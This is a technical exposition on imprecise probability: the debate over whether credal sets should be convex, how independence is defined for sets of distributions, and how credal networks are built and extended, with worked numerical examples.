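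Two variables can be independent at every extreme point of a set and still be very strongly connected. Cozman repeats an example by de Campos and Moral in which two variables are both certainly 0 under one distribution and both certainly 1 under the other. They are trivially independent under each distribution, because their values are already certain. Under every other distribution in the convex hull, they are perfectly correlated. A person who holds this set gives the first variable any probability from 0 to 1 of being 0, but once she learns that the second is 0, she is certain that the first is too. The same happens if she gives up convexity and holds only the two extreme points, because she can then rule out one of them.

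### The argument that a set and its hull are the same belief

The usual case for convexity has three premises. The first is that a credal set and its convex hull have the same lower and upper expectations for every bet. The second is that the role of beliefs is to guide choice, so two states of belief that lead to the same choices in every situation are the same state. The third, which often goes unstated, is that a person's beliefs affect her choices only through lower and upper expectations. It follows that a set and its hull represent the same state of belief, so the set may as well be convex.

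The first premise is arithmetic, but the second is a view about what beliefs are, and not everyone accepts it. An engineer who knows that a coin's rate of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 seems to know something that a colleague who also allows every rate in between does not, even if neither ever bets.

The third premise holds for many theories of preference. Suppose a person prefers one option to another when its expected payoff is higher under every member of her set. Its expected payoff is then also higher under every average of members, so the hull produces the same preferences. Cozman adds that the largest set compatible with a person's preferences is obviously appealing because it commits her to nothing beyond them. *Separation Properties* concludes that insisting on independence for every member is excessive from a behavioural point of view, since this would treat a set and its hull as different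 beliefs.

### Choosing among three options

Levi's own rule for choice conflicts with the third premise. It limits a rational person to options he calls E-admissible, those that are best (or tied for best) under at least one distribution in her set.

Suppose E is the event that the first coin lands heads, so that E has probability 0.2 or 0.8. The options are a payoff of 1 if E occurs, a payoff of 1 if E does not occur, and a certain payoff of 0.6.

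| Probability of E | Bet on E | Bet against E | Sure payoff | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | bet against E |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | sure payoff |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | bet on E |

The sure payoff is best when the probability of E lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Neither member of the two-member set gives such a probability, so the sure payoff is not E-admissible for that set. It is E-admissible for the convex hull, because the hull contains the equal average of the two members, which does give such a probability. Levi's further test, which is to avoid the worst outcome, then selects the sure payoff, because either bet may pay nothing. Someone who applies the same two steps to the two-member set must choose one of the bets.

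Telling the sets apart in this way takes at least three options. The sure payoff is best under the low distribution when the only alternative is the bet on E, and under the high distribution when the only alternative is the bet against E. Seidenfeld notes in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that knowing which options are E-admissible in each pair does not generally determine which are E-admissible in the whole menu.

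Rules that rely on pairwise comparisons or on lower expectations give the same result for both sets. Under a rule called maximality, an option is admissible unless some single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every member, and all three options are admissible for both sets. A rule that picks the option with the highest lower expectation chooses the sure payoff for both sets, since each bet has a lower expectation of only 0.2.

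Kyburg and Pittarelli had already constructed a three-option problem of this kind. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, prove that such a problem exists for any two different sets of distributions. Take a distribution p that belongs to one set but not the other, and let m be its smallest positive probability. If p gives every state a positive probability, the options are a sure payment of m and, for each state, a bet that pays m divided by that state's probability under p. Under p, every option has an expected payoff of m. Any other distribution makes at least one state more probable than p does, so the bet on that state is worth more than m. The sure payment is therefore E-admissible exactly when p belongs to the set. A small change to the bets covers distributions that give some states probability zero. When p gives E a probability of 0.5,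 this construction gives the coin example with a sure payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.6.

The theorem refutes the third premise for anyone who accepts E-admissibility, but it does not show that the smaller set leads to better choices. In the coin example it arguably leads to worse ones. Someone who has no idea whether the probability of E is 0.2 or 0.8 might sensibly take 0.6 for sure over a bet that could be worth only 0.2, but the two-member set rules out this hedge.

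Seidenfeld and colleagues give a second example in which averaging causes the problem. A doctor must choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 works only if the patient is not allergic, and treatment 2 only if the patient is. The doctor consults two medical experts, who disagree about the probabilities of an allergy and of sunshine but agree that the two events are independent. For a fee of 0.01, she can also commit to a weather plan, using treatment 1 if it is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny.

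| Distribution | Allergy | Sunshine | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Weather plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The weather plan is never best according to either expert. But under the average of their distributions, allergy and sunshine are positively correlated, the probability of an allergy on a sunny day is 0.56, and the weather plan is best. A doctor who takes the convex hull may therefore pay to let the weather decide the treatment, although both experts consider the weather irrelevant.

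This result depends on the doctor choosing a complete plan in advance. Suppose instead that she can either treat the patient at once or pay the fee, look at the weather and then choose. Seidenfeld and colleagues hold that paying is then inadmissible whether or not the set is convex, and they believe that Levi would agree.

### Levi's defence of averages

Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, recalls that the psychologist Duncan Luce raised the conflict with independence when Levi first presented his ideas in the 1970s. Levi answered that when a person's probabilities are indeterminate, one can ask only whether learning one thing changes her set of beliefs about another. Suppose she holds the hull of the low and high distributions and sees the first coin land heads. Her probability for heads on the second coin ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 before the toss and still does afterwards.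 The first coin is therefore irrelevant to the second in Levi's sense, even though the coins are dependent under nearly every distribution in her set.

In his positive argument for convexity, Levi treats a set of distributions as an unresolved conflict. Seidenfeld's memorial slides for the Society for Imprecise Probabilities (SIPTA), *Isaac Levi* (2019), quote a 2005 talk in which Levi says that a person in conflict should avoid ruling out any potential resolution. A weighted average is one such resolution, since it gives each side some influence, and excluding it would settle part of the question before any inquiry. Levi applies the same idea to groups. When two people disagree, the neutral state from which they can investigate together is the convex hull of their combined sets.

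In the same talk Levi denies that the three-option examples refute convexity. He accepts that E-admissibility can distinguish a set from its hull, but he does not think this shows that a rational person may hold the smaller set. He also notes that his opponents, like him, want principles of rationality to impose as few restrictions as possible. Levi's principle allows every compromise between the distributions but does not allow a non-convex set of beliefs, while his opponents allow both convex and non-convex sets.

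The medical example shows a drawback of his principle. The experts disagree about the rate of allergies but agree that the weather is irrelevant. If a resolution should preserve what both sides accept, the average is unacceptable, because it loses the only judgement they share about how the variables are related. Kyburg and Pittarelli make a similar point about combining expert opinions, but they add that losing the independence does not matter if it is a coincidence in each expert's numbers. It matters when the experts meant the variables to be independent and perhaps used this judgement to work out their numbers.

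### Known facts and betting losses

Kyburg and Pittarelli also object that averages can contradict what a person knows. They describe a die made to favour either 1 over 2 or 2 over 1. The favoured face has probability 3/12, the other has 1/12, and the remaining four faces have 1/6 each. The equal average of the two possibilities is a fair die, which the person knows she does not have. A defender of convexity can reply that the members of the set are acceptable betting rates, and that any rate between 1/12 and 3/12 is acceptable for a single bet on 1. Kyburg and Pittarelli answer that, over a long series of tosses, only one of the two extreme rates breaks even.

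They support this with a betting argument. Someone believes that a coin's probability of heads, p, lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and that its tosses are independent. She averages the distributions for p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. She posts odds accordingly. An opponent sells her, for $13, a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and buys from her, for $25.50, a ticket that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair by her odds. The opponent's expected gain per pair of tosses is

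−250p² + 150p − 12.50,

which is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive everywhere in between, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the same thing can happen to someone whose odds respect independence. Suppose she posts odds for two independent tosses of a coin, using 0.3 as the probability of heads. An opponent pays her $9 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and charges her $18 for a ticket that returns $60 if the first toss is heads. Both prices are fair by her odds. If the true probability of heads is p, her expected gain is −100(p − 0.3)², so she loses on average unless p is exactly 0.3. She loses because she posted exact odds for a coin whose bias she does not know. Someone whose belief is the whole hull need not post such odds, and can decline Kyburg and Pittarelli's pair of tickets, which has an expected payoff of zero or less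 under every member of the hull.

### Adding a node for the unknown distribution

Whether the average of the low and high distributions is a reasonable belief depends partly on how one interprets the set. Under the sensitivity-analysis interpretation, the average is not a candidate, but it can still describe someone's opinion about the tosses. A person who is 50% confident in each specification should give two heads a probability of 0.34. She should also treat the first toss as evidence about the second, because for her the tosses are independent only given the specification.

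A larger graph can display this. If the mint's specification becomes a variable with an arrow to each coin, every average of the low and high distributions corresponds to a distribution over three variables that factorises along the graph. Only the table for the specification varies, so the resulting set is convex and also satisfies the DAG condition. The same construction works for any finite set of distributions that fit one graph, by adding a variable that identifies the correct distribution and has an arrow to every variable whose table differs between members. However, the new graph displays many of the original independencies only given the added variable, which the person may never observe. The construction also suits the sensitivity-analysis reading better than Levi's, because on his view there need be no correct distribution for the new variable to identify.

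Cozman uses a related idea to justify strong independence in some cases. A distribution over a series of tosses is exchangeable if the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. Averaging preserves exchangeability but can destroy independence. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, any exchangeable distribution over an infinite series of tosses is an average of distributions under which the tosses are independent and have a fixed rate of heads. A person who regards the series as exchangeable but has ambiguous beliefs about it can therefore hold a convex set of distributions over the rate. If every extreme point of that set assigns probability 1 to a single rate, her beliefs about the tosses are the convex hull of a set of distributions under which the tosses are completely independent, which is strong independence.

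Apart from such cases, Cozman finds strong independence hard to justify. He thinks it is popular because people want to keep both ordinary independence and convexity. He considers definitions that concern the whole set more intuitive if convexity is required, and complete independence more general and easier to defend if it is not. Convexity brings little computational benefit once a model contains independencies, because factorising accounts for most of the computation.

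His case for complete independence relies on axioms from Seidenfeld and colleagues for choosing from menus of any size. These axioms lead to general sets of distributions, which need not be convex. Under one axiom, an option a person rejects from a menu cannot become acceptable when the menu grows. In *Coherent Choice Functions, Desirability and Indifference*, Van Camp, De Cooman and colleagues later modified the axioms to connect them more closely with theories about which gambles a person finds desirable.

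Cozman adapts an example of Seidenfeld's to detect complete independence from a person's choices. A bookmaker quotes one price for a ticket that pays 1 if the second coin lands heads, and cancels the deal unless the first coin lands heads. He quotes another price for the same ticket, and cancels that deal unless the first coin lands tails. A customer may buy or sell either ticket, or do nothing. If the coins are independent under a distribution, the second coin has the same probability of heads in both cases, so two different prices cannot both be fair. At least one trade then has a positive expected payoff, provided that the distribution gives both outcomes of the first coin positive probability. If every distribution in a person's set meets these conditions, she will never find doing nothing E-admissible when the prices differ. If her set also contains the average of the low and high distributions,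 prices of 0.68 and 0.32 are both fair under that average, and doing nothing becomes E-admissible.

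## Building the joint set from a set at each node

People who work with graphs and credal sets usually specify a set of joint distributions indirectly, by drawing a graph and giving a range of probabilities at each node, as the doctor did with the flu graph. A credal network consists of a DAG and, for each variable and each setting of its parents, a set of distributions for that variable. These local sets replace the tables of a Bayesian network. The flu network has five local sets, one for flu and two for each of its two symptoms (with flu and without it).

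Most authors require local sets to be closed and convex. For a yes-or-no variable, such a set is an interval of probabilities. The intervals may come from experts or from data, and a modeller can also obtain them by widening exact probabilities. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) uses widening to protect privacy. An attacker who sees a published Bayesian network can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the data behind it, and publishing a credal network instead makes this harder. One of the paper's methods, ε-contamination, starts from a distribution p and a number ε between 0 and 1. The local set contains every distribution r with r(x) ≥ (1 − ε) · p(x) for each value x. If p gives an event probability 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the local set is the interval from 0.27 to 0.37.

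### One network, several joint sets

The product formula depends on independence, which has several definitions for sets of distributions. The local sets of a credal network therefore do not determine a single joint model, unlike the tables of a Bayesian network. An extension of a credal network is a joint credal set that agrees with its local sets and with a chosen definition of independence, so the same network has a different extension for each definition.

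A graph with two nodes and no arrow is enough to show this. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (De Bock, 2017) uses two coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. The table gives the bounds on the probability of exactly one head.

| What the missing arrow means | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the coins may be related in any way | 0 | 1 |
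| Seeing one coin land leaves the range for the other unchanged | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The coins are independent under every distribution, or at every extreme point | 0.375 | 0.625 |

If the coins may be related in any way, they could both be fair and always land alike, or always land differently. Under the strictest reading, the upper bound comes from giving one coin probability 1/4 and the other 3/4. De Bock favours a reading between these two, which concerns the whole set of beliefs and does not require independence under any single distribution.

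*Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (Cozman 2013, first published in 1998) gives an example with five yes-or-no variables, F, B, L, D and H, and arrows from F to L, from F and B to D, and from D to H. The probabilities of F and B each lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and all the other tables are exact. If the joint set is the convex hull of the products of local distributions, the probability of D given L lies between 0.386 and 0.446. If the only constraints are the numbers at the nodes, with no judgement of independence, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Nearly all the information about D given L therefore comes from the missing arrows, although the network looks almost fully specified.

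### Free choice at each node

A credal network is separately specified if choosing a distribution from one local set never limits the choice from another, whether the sets belong to different variables or to different parent settings of the same variable. In the doctor's network, choosing 60% for the rate of fever among flu patients does not limit the choice of rate among other patients.

Listing the possible numbers at each node does not guarantee that they can be chosen independently. Da Rocha and Cozman (2013), in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, consider a network with an arrow from A to B and two extreme values for each of its three probabilities. If the choices are free, the joint set has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extreme points. But a modeller might have only two complete sets of numbers in mind, and the joint set would then have only two extreme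 points. Da Rocha and Cozman prefer free choice because it gives the largest set and adds no constraint that the modeller did not state. Free choice is still an assumption about the modeller's beliefs, and it was false for the mint's coins, which shared one specification.

### The strong extension

Write K(Xᵢ | πᵢ) for the local set of variable Xᵢ when its parents have the values πᵢ. If a network is separately specified, one can choose a distribution from every local set and multiply along the graph. Collecting the results for all possible choices gives the complete extension:

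K_C = { P : P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | π₁) × … × P(xₙ | πₙ), with each P(Xᵢ | πᵢ) in K(Xᵢ | πᵢ) }

The complete extension K_C consists of every distribution that factorises along the graph and agrees with the local sets, so it satisfies the DAG condition. The doctor's credal set for the flu graph is a complete extension. The strong extension is the convex hull of K_C, so it also contains averages of the distributions in K_C, which may not factorise.

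Most authors take the hull formula as the definition of the strong extension. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2000) instead defines it as the largest joint set that agrees with the local sets and satisfies the Markov condition read as strong independence, meaning that each variable is strongly independent of its non-descendants given its parents. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the two definitions give the same set if the local sets are convex.

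One half of the proof shows that the hull meets the requirements. In K_C, each variable is completely independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so it is strongly independent of them in the hull. The hull also agrees with the local sets. Under an average of products, the distribution of a variable given its parents is an average of the distributions that the products assign, and a convex local set contains all such averages. This step requires convexity. If a coin's local set allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads, the hull includes distributions that give heads probability 0.5, which the local set excludes.

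The other half of the proof shows that no larger set meets the requirements. Cozman proves this in a few lines, and Mauá and Cozman give a fuller argument that adds the variables one at a time, parents before children. Let K be any joint set that meets the requirements.

1. For the first variable alone, every distribution in K comes from that variable's local set.
2. Suppose that every distribution K gives for the first i variables is an average of products of local distributions.
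3. By strong independence, every distribution K gives for the first i + 1 variables is an average of distributions of the form P(x₁, …, xᵢ) × P(xᵢ₊₁ | πᵢ₊₁), where the last factor comes from a local set.
4. By step 2, P(x₁, …, xᵢ) is an average of products. Multiplying each of these products by the last factor gives longer products, so the whole expression is also an average of products.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 until no variables remain shows that K lies inside the hull.

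Mauá and Cozman also prove that the extreme points of the local sets are enough to build the strong extension. A local distribution that is not an extreme point is an average of extreme points, so expanding a product that contains it gives an average of products of extreme points. For example, if one coin has probability 0.5 of heads, halfway between the extremes 0.2 and 0.8, and a second, independent coin has probability 0.2, their joint distribution is the equal average of the joint distributions for (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2).

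### A chain of four variables

*Separation Properties* uses a chain W → X → Y → Z of yes-or-no variables with an interval at every node. Small letters stand for "yes".

| Probability of | Given | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| w | (no parents) | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| x | w | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| x | not w | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| y | x | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| y | not x | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| z | y | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| z | not y | 0.1 to 0.2 |

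Seven intervals with two endpoints each give 2⁷ = 128 ways to choose one endpoint from every interval. Each choice gives a Bayesian network, and the strong extension is the convex hull of the 128 resulting distributions. Mauá and Cozman prove that every combination of local extreme points is an extreme point of the strong extension, so none of the 128 is redundant.

The selections at the endpoints are enough to find the bounds on p(x), p(y) and p(z). If six of the seven numbers stay fixed, each of these probabilities changes linearly with the seventh, so its minimum and maximum are at the ends of that number's interval. One can therefore work along the chain without listing all 128 cases.

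The probability of x is

p(x) = p(w) · p(x | w) + (1 − p(w)) · p(x | not w).

The lower bound on p(x) uses the lowest conditional probabilities, 0.1 with w and 0.8 without it. It also uses the highest p(w), 0.3, because x is much less likely with w than without it. This gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. The upper bound uses the highest conditional probabilities, 0.2 and 0.9, and the lowest p(w), 0.2, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76.

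The same reasoning applies to y, which is slightly less likely with x than without it. The lower bound on p(y) therefore combines the lowest conditional probabilities, 0.4 and 0.5, with the highest value of p(x), giving 0.76 × 0.4 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.424. The upper bound combines the highest conditional probabilities, 0.5 and 0.6, with the lowest value of p(x), giving 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.541.

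The direction changes at z because z is more likely with y than without it. The lower bound on p(z) therefore uses the lowest value of p(y) with the conditional probabilities 0.7 and 0.1, giving 0.424 × 0.7 + 0.576 × 0.1 = 0.3544. The upper bound uses the highest value of p(y) with 0.8 and 0.2, giving 0.541 × 0.8 + 0.459 × 0.2 = 0.5246.

Each bound on p(z) comes from a single selection of endpoints, which the next table traces from the start of the chain.

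| Quantity | For the lowest p(z) | For the highest p(z) |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| x given w, x given not w | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Resulting p(x) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| y given x, y given not x | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Resulting p(y) | 0.424 | 0.541 |
| z given y, z given not y | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Resulting p(z) | 0.3544 | 0.5246 |

The lowest p(z) requires the highest p(x), because x makes y less likely and y makes z more likely. Reaching it also requires that the choice of probabilities at one node doesn't restrict the choices at the others. For example, if the low value of p(w) could not occur together with the high values of p(x | w) and p(x | not w), p(x) could not reach 0.76 and the lower bound on p(z) would rise.

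Ambiguity can grow or shrink along the chain. The intervals for w, x, y and z have widths 0.1, 0.17, 0.117 and about 0.17. At each step, the parent's width is multiplied by the size of the parent's effect on the child, and the child's own interval adds 0.1. Since x changes the probability of y by only 0.1, the ambiguity about x adds just 0.017 to the width for y.

Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, define the bounds for a chain of any length in the same way, as the minimum and maximum over all combinations of local distributions. Variables with more than two values need more care, because their probabilities must add up to one. In one of their examples, a variable A has four values, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. Of the 16 ways to choose an endpoint for each value, only the six with two low and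 two high probabilities add up to one. If the lower bounds on the probability of an event B given these four values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the lowest probability of B is 0.52, which occurs when the first two values each have probability 0.3 and the other two each have 0.2.

The number of combinations of extreme points can be enormous even for small networks. Da Rocha and Cozman describe a variable with three parents, where all four variables have three values and every local set has three extreme points. The child has one local set for each of the 27 settings of its parents, and each parent has one, so there are 30 local sets and 3³⁰ combinations, more than 200 trillion.

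### Where the reading of independence matters in the chain

The calculations for p(x), p(y) and p(z) used only the probability of each variable given its parent. They did not use independence, so a joint set without the independence constraints from the missing arrows has the same three bounds.

Independence matters for the probability of y given w. In the strong extension, Y depends on W only through X at every extreme point, so the bounds come from

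p(y | w) = p(x | w) · p(y | x) + (1 − p(x | w)) · p(y | not x),

which ranges from 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59. Without a judgement of independence, the probability of y given w can be anything from 0 to 1. The intervals limit how often y occurs among all cases of x and among all cases of not-x, and they leave open how those occurrences divide between w and not-w.

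Averages in the strong extension can also violate the independencies of the chain. Take two selections that both use 0.2 for x given w and 0.8 for x given not w. The first has p(w) = 0.2 and p(y | x) = 0.4, the second has p(w) = 0.3 and p(y | x) = 0.5, and they agree on everything else. In their equal average, the probability of y given x is 0.46 if w is true and about 0.447 if it is false, so the average does not factorise along the chain. Rocchi and colleagues write that every distribution in a strong extension factorises along the graph. That is true of the products but not of all their averages, so the strong extension of this network fails the DAG condition, although its complete extension satisfies it.

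### Exact and empty local sets

In ε-contamination, setting ε to 0 leaves only the original distribution, and setting it to 1 allows every distribution. These two extremes help check what a credal network means.

If every local set contains a single distribution, the network is an ordinary Bayesian network, as *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) notes. The complete and strong extensions then contain the same single distribution, and De Bock shows that his weaker reading gives the same result. The missing arrows are still needed, because if all seven probabilities in the chain were exact and the modeller made no judgement of independence, many joint distributions would agree with them.

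At the other extreme, a local set that contains every distribution does not constrain how its node depends on its parents. Suppose nothing is known about how Y depends on X, so that both intervals for y run from 0 to 1. The bounds on p(x) stay at 0.59 and 0.76, but p(y) can now take any value. The bounds on p(z) become 0.1 and 0.8, the lowest probability of z without y and the highest with it. Information about W and X no longer helps to predict Z.

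If every local set contains every distribution, the complete extension is M(G). The strong extension is the convex hull of M(G), which contains every distribution for any graph. A comment in the literature on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that uses convex sets of distributions in place of single ones, describes a related construction for undirected graphs. The construction fixes one factor and takes the convex hull of all the distributions that the other factors could produce.

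A network can still give a useful answer when one conditional probability is unspecified. Cozman and Mauá (2020) illustrate this in *Credal Networks* with the three prisoners puzzle. The king decides independently whether to execute each prisoner, with probability 1/2, and it turns out that exactly one will die. The guard knows which one and tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 will be released. If prisoner 3 is to die, the guard must name prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is to die, the guard can name either of the others, and names prisoner 2 with some probability d. The probability that prisoner 1 will die is then d/(1 + d), which is at most 1/2 for any d.

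If the guard chooses by a fair coin toss, the probability that prisoner 1 will be executed is 1/3, the same as before the guard spoke. If nothing is known about how the guard chooses, d can be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability ranges from 0 to 1/2. Prisoner 1 therefore knows that he is at least as likely to live as to die, even though the local set for the guard's choice contains every distribution. If the probability of execution for each prisoner is also uncertain, between 19/40 and 21/40, the upper bound rises to 441/802, or about 0.55.

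### How the construction developed

Mauá and Cozman trace Bayesian networks with sets of probabilities to a 1990 paper by M. T. Lamata and S. Moral. Researchers wanted to avoid stating many exact probabilities and to learn how much a Bayesian network's conclusions depend on its numbers. Mauá and Cozman (2021), in *30 Years of Credal Networks*, add that people in artificial intelligence hoped to unite several rival ways of representing uncertainty. In 1993 J. Cano, M. Delgado and Moral published an axiomatic framework for calculating with such networks. Early work in this tradition treated the strong extension as the only meaning of a credal network.

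In the 1990s, partly because of Walley's 1991 book, researchers came to accept that independence can be defined in several ways for sets of distributions. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (Cozman 2013, first published in 1997) compares two ways of combining local sets. The first takes every joint distribution that agrees with the local sets, without assuming any independence, and Cozman calls it in many ways the most natural choice. The second takes the convex hull of the products of local distributions, which Cozman, following Walley, calls a "type-1" combination.

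Cozman's five-variable example appeared the next year and showed how uninformative the larger set can be. He then proposed that the definition of a network should include a list of irrelevance judgements and a method for combining the local sets, as well as the graph and the local sets. He proved Theorem 1 in 2000, and the journal article *Credal networks* (2000) stated that one network admits several extensions. He had previously called these models "Quasi-Bayesian networks" and took the name "credal networks" from Marco Zaffalon.

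The strong extension is still the most popular choice, but De Bock prefers the complete extension because it has a clear sensitivity-analysis interpretation, which the strong extension lacks. He does not understand why most authors choose the strong extension. Sangalli and colleagues also work with the complete extension. De Bock considers the disagreement mainly philosophical, since both extensions give the same lower and upper probabilities, including conditional ones. Mauá and Cozman agree that most algorithms would work equally well for either, but note that the choice can affect some results about decisions.

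## Sets in which the choice at one node limits the choice at another

The complete and strong extensions assume free choice at every node, but many credal sets that satisfy the DAG condition do not allow it. A person may know that two probabilities are related without knowing either one.

### One coin tossed twice

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and someone will toss it twice. The credal set contains the same low and high distributions as the set for the mint's pair of coins, and the graph with no arrow represents it. Under either distribution, the probability of exactly one head is 0.32.

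If we describe the same situation by local sets, each toss has probability 0.2 or 0.8 of landing heads, and choosing the probability for each toss separately gives four combinations.

| First toss | Second toss | Two heads | Exactly one head | Possible for one coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.68 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.68 | no |

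The two extra combinations, in which the coin changes its bias between tosses, widen the probability of exactly one head from 0.32 to a range of 0.32 to 0.68. The bounds on the probability of two heads stay at 0.04 and 0.64, so someone who checked only those would not notice the error. But a ticket that pays $100 for exactly one head is worth $32, and a person who reasons from the larger set may refuse to sell it for $50.

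The error grows with the number of tosses. For ten tosses there are still two possible distributions, but choosing the bias freely for each toss gives 1,024. The probability of exactly five heads is about 0.026 under both possible distributions, while with free choice it can reach about 0.32, when five tosses have one bias and five have the other.

As with the mint's coins, the graph and the local sets do not settle which set the person holds. Free choice is at least safe, because its bounds always contain the correct ones. (Economists who study choices over time call a set of priors with this kind of freedom "rectangular".)

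### Separate, table-wise and global specification

*Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Antonucci, 2008) illustrates the main kinds of specification with a fork of three yes-or-no variables. If we take the parent to be vaccination and its two children to be fever and cough, then between 20% and 30% of patients are vaccinated. Fever occurs in 30% to 40% of vaccinated patients and 40% to 50% of the others. Cough occurs in 50% to 60% of vaccinated patients and 60% to 70% of the others.

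In a separate specification, all five numbers vary freely. Fever could have a probability of 40% in both groups, so the vaccine might make no difference. In a table-wise specification, which the literature calls "extensive", the modeller lists whole conditional tables for each variable. The fever table might give either 30% for vaccinated people and 40% for unvaccinated people, or 40% and 50%, so the vaccine lowers the rate of fever by exactly ten points whichever table is right. The choice of table for one variable still doesn't limit the choice for another. In a global specification, the modeller lists complete networks, and any number can depend on any other. Fever might be rarer where more people are vaccinated, because fewer infections circulate. One network would combine a 20% vaccination rate with the higher fever table, and the other would combine a 30% rate with the lower table.

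| Specification | Combinations of extreme values | Probability that a patient with fever is vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 32 | 0.130 to 0.300 |
| Table-wise | 8 | 0.158 to 0.255 |
| Global (the two networks above) | 2 | 0.167 to 0.243 |

Convexity can undo these links. Suppose the network with 20% vaccinated and the lower fever table is averaged equally with the one with 30% vaccinated and the higher table. Fever then has probability 36% among vaccinated patients and about 44.7% among the others. The difference is 8.7 points, although it is ten points in both networks and in every average of the two tables. The second network has a larger share of vaccinated patients, so averaging the joint distributions weights its fever table more heavily for vaccinated patients than for the others. Da Rocha and Cozman warn of this effect and give it as one reason against specifying whole tables.

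### Where linked sets come from

A modeller can link the choices at two nodes just by reversing an arrow. The graphs A → B and B → A have the same M(G), so for a single distribution it does not matter which one is used. Antonucci considers a separately specified network on A → B in which P(a) lies between 1/4 and 1/2, P(b | a) lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and P(b | not a) is exactly 3/4. He converts its four extreme networks to the graph B → A. The resulting values include P(b) = 5/8, P(a | b) = 1/2 and P(a | not b) = 2/3, which do not all come from the same network. Combining them freely would give P(a) = 9/16, which is above the original upper bound of 1/2. Whether the local choices are free therefore depends on which of the two equivalent graphs the modeller draws.

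Missing data also link the choices at different nodes. In another of Antonucci's examples, the chain A → B → C has four records, and the last is missing the value of B.

| Record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | missing | yes |

If the missing value is "yes", the relative frequencies give P(b | a) = 1 and P(c | b) = 2/3. If it is "no", they give P(b | a) = 2/3 and P(c | b) = 1/2. The other estimates are the same either way. No completion of the data gives P(b | a) = 1 together with P(c | b) = 1/2. C is true in three of the four cases, and both completions give P(c) = 3/4. Choosing the two estimates independently lets P(c) range from 5/8 to 5/6, even though no value of C is missing.

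Prior beliefs can have the same effect when there are few data. The imprecise Dirichlet model adds a fixed number of hypothetical records to the data and allows every way of dividing them among the possible cases. Cano and colleagues apply it to a fork with X as the parent of Y and Z, using one record of (x₁, y₁, z₁), one of (x₂, y₁, z₁) and two hypothetical records. If every table uses the same hypothetical records, the upper probability of x₁ given y₁ and z₁ is 0.8. If each table can have its own, it rises to about 0.96, because the table for X can use records that make x₁ more likely while the tables for Y and Z use records that make y₁ and z₁ less likely given x₂.

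Some modellers specify only comparisons, such as that a disease is at least as likely with smoking as without it. Each comparison constrains two probabilities in the same table. Mauá and Cozman mention constraints on four probabilities at once, for example that the combined effect of two causes is at least as large as the sum of their separate effects.

### Adding a node that indexes the choice

Antonucci and Zaffalon (2008), in *Decision-theoretic specification of credal networks*, represent these links in the graph by adding a node that indexes the choice, much as the mint's specification became a node with an arrow to each coin. The index node's local set contains every distribution over its values, and each node it governs has exact probabilities given the index's value.

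For the coin, the index is the bias, which is either low or high. Only the index now has a local set with more than one member, so no choice at one node limits the choice at another. The larger network is therefore separately specified, and it excludes the impossible combinations. If w is the probability that the bias is high, the probability of two heads is 0.04 + 0.6w, and the probability of exactly one head is 0.32 for every w.

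Antonucci proves that this works in general. Each extreme point of the index's local set puts all the probability on one value, which gives back one of the original combinations. Once the index is summed out, the larger network therefore has the same strong extension as the original. This result concerns convex hulls, so to recover only the two original coin distributions, one has to limit the index to w = 0 and w = 1.

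The position of the index nodes shows the kind of specification:

- One index with an arrow to every node gives a global specification.
- A separate index for each variable gives a table-wise specification.
- An index placed between a variable and its parents gives a separate specification, because the parents' values determine which values the index can take.

The last arrangement avoids listing whole tables. If a variable's parents have ten possible settings and each local set has three extreme points, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible tables, but the index needs at most 30 values.

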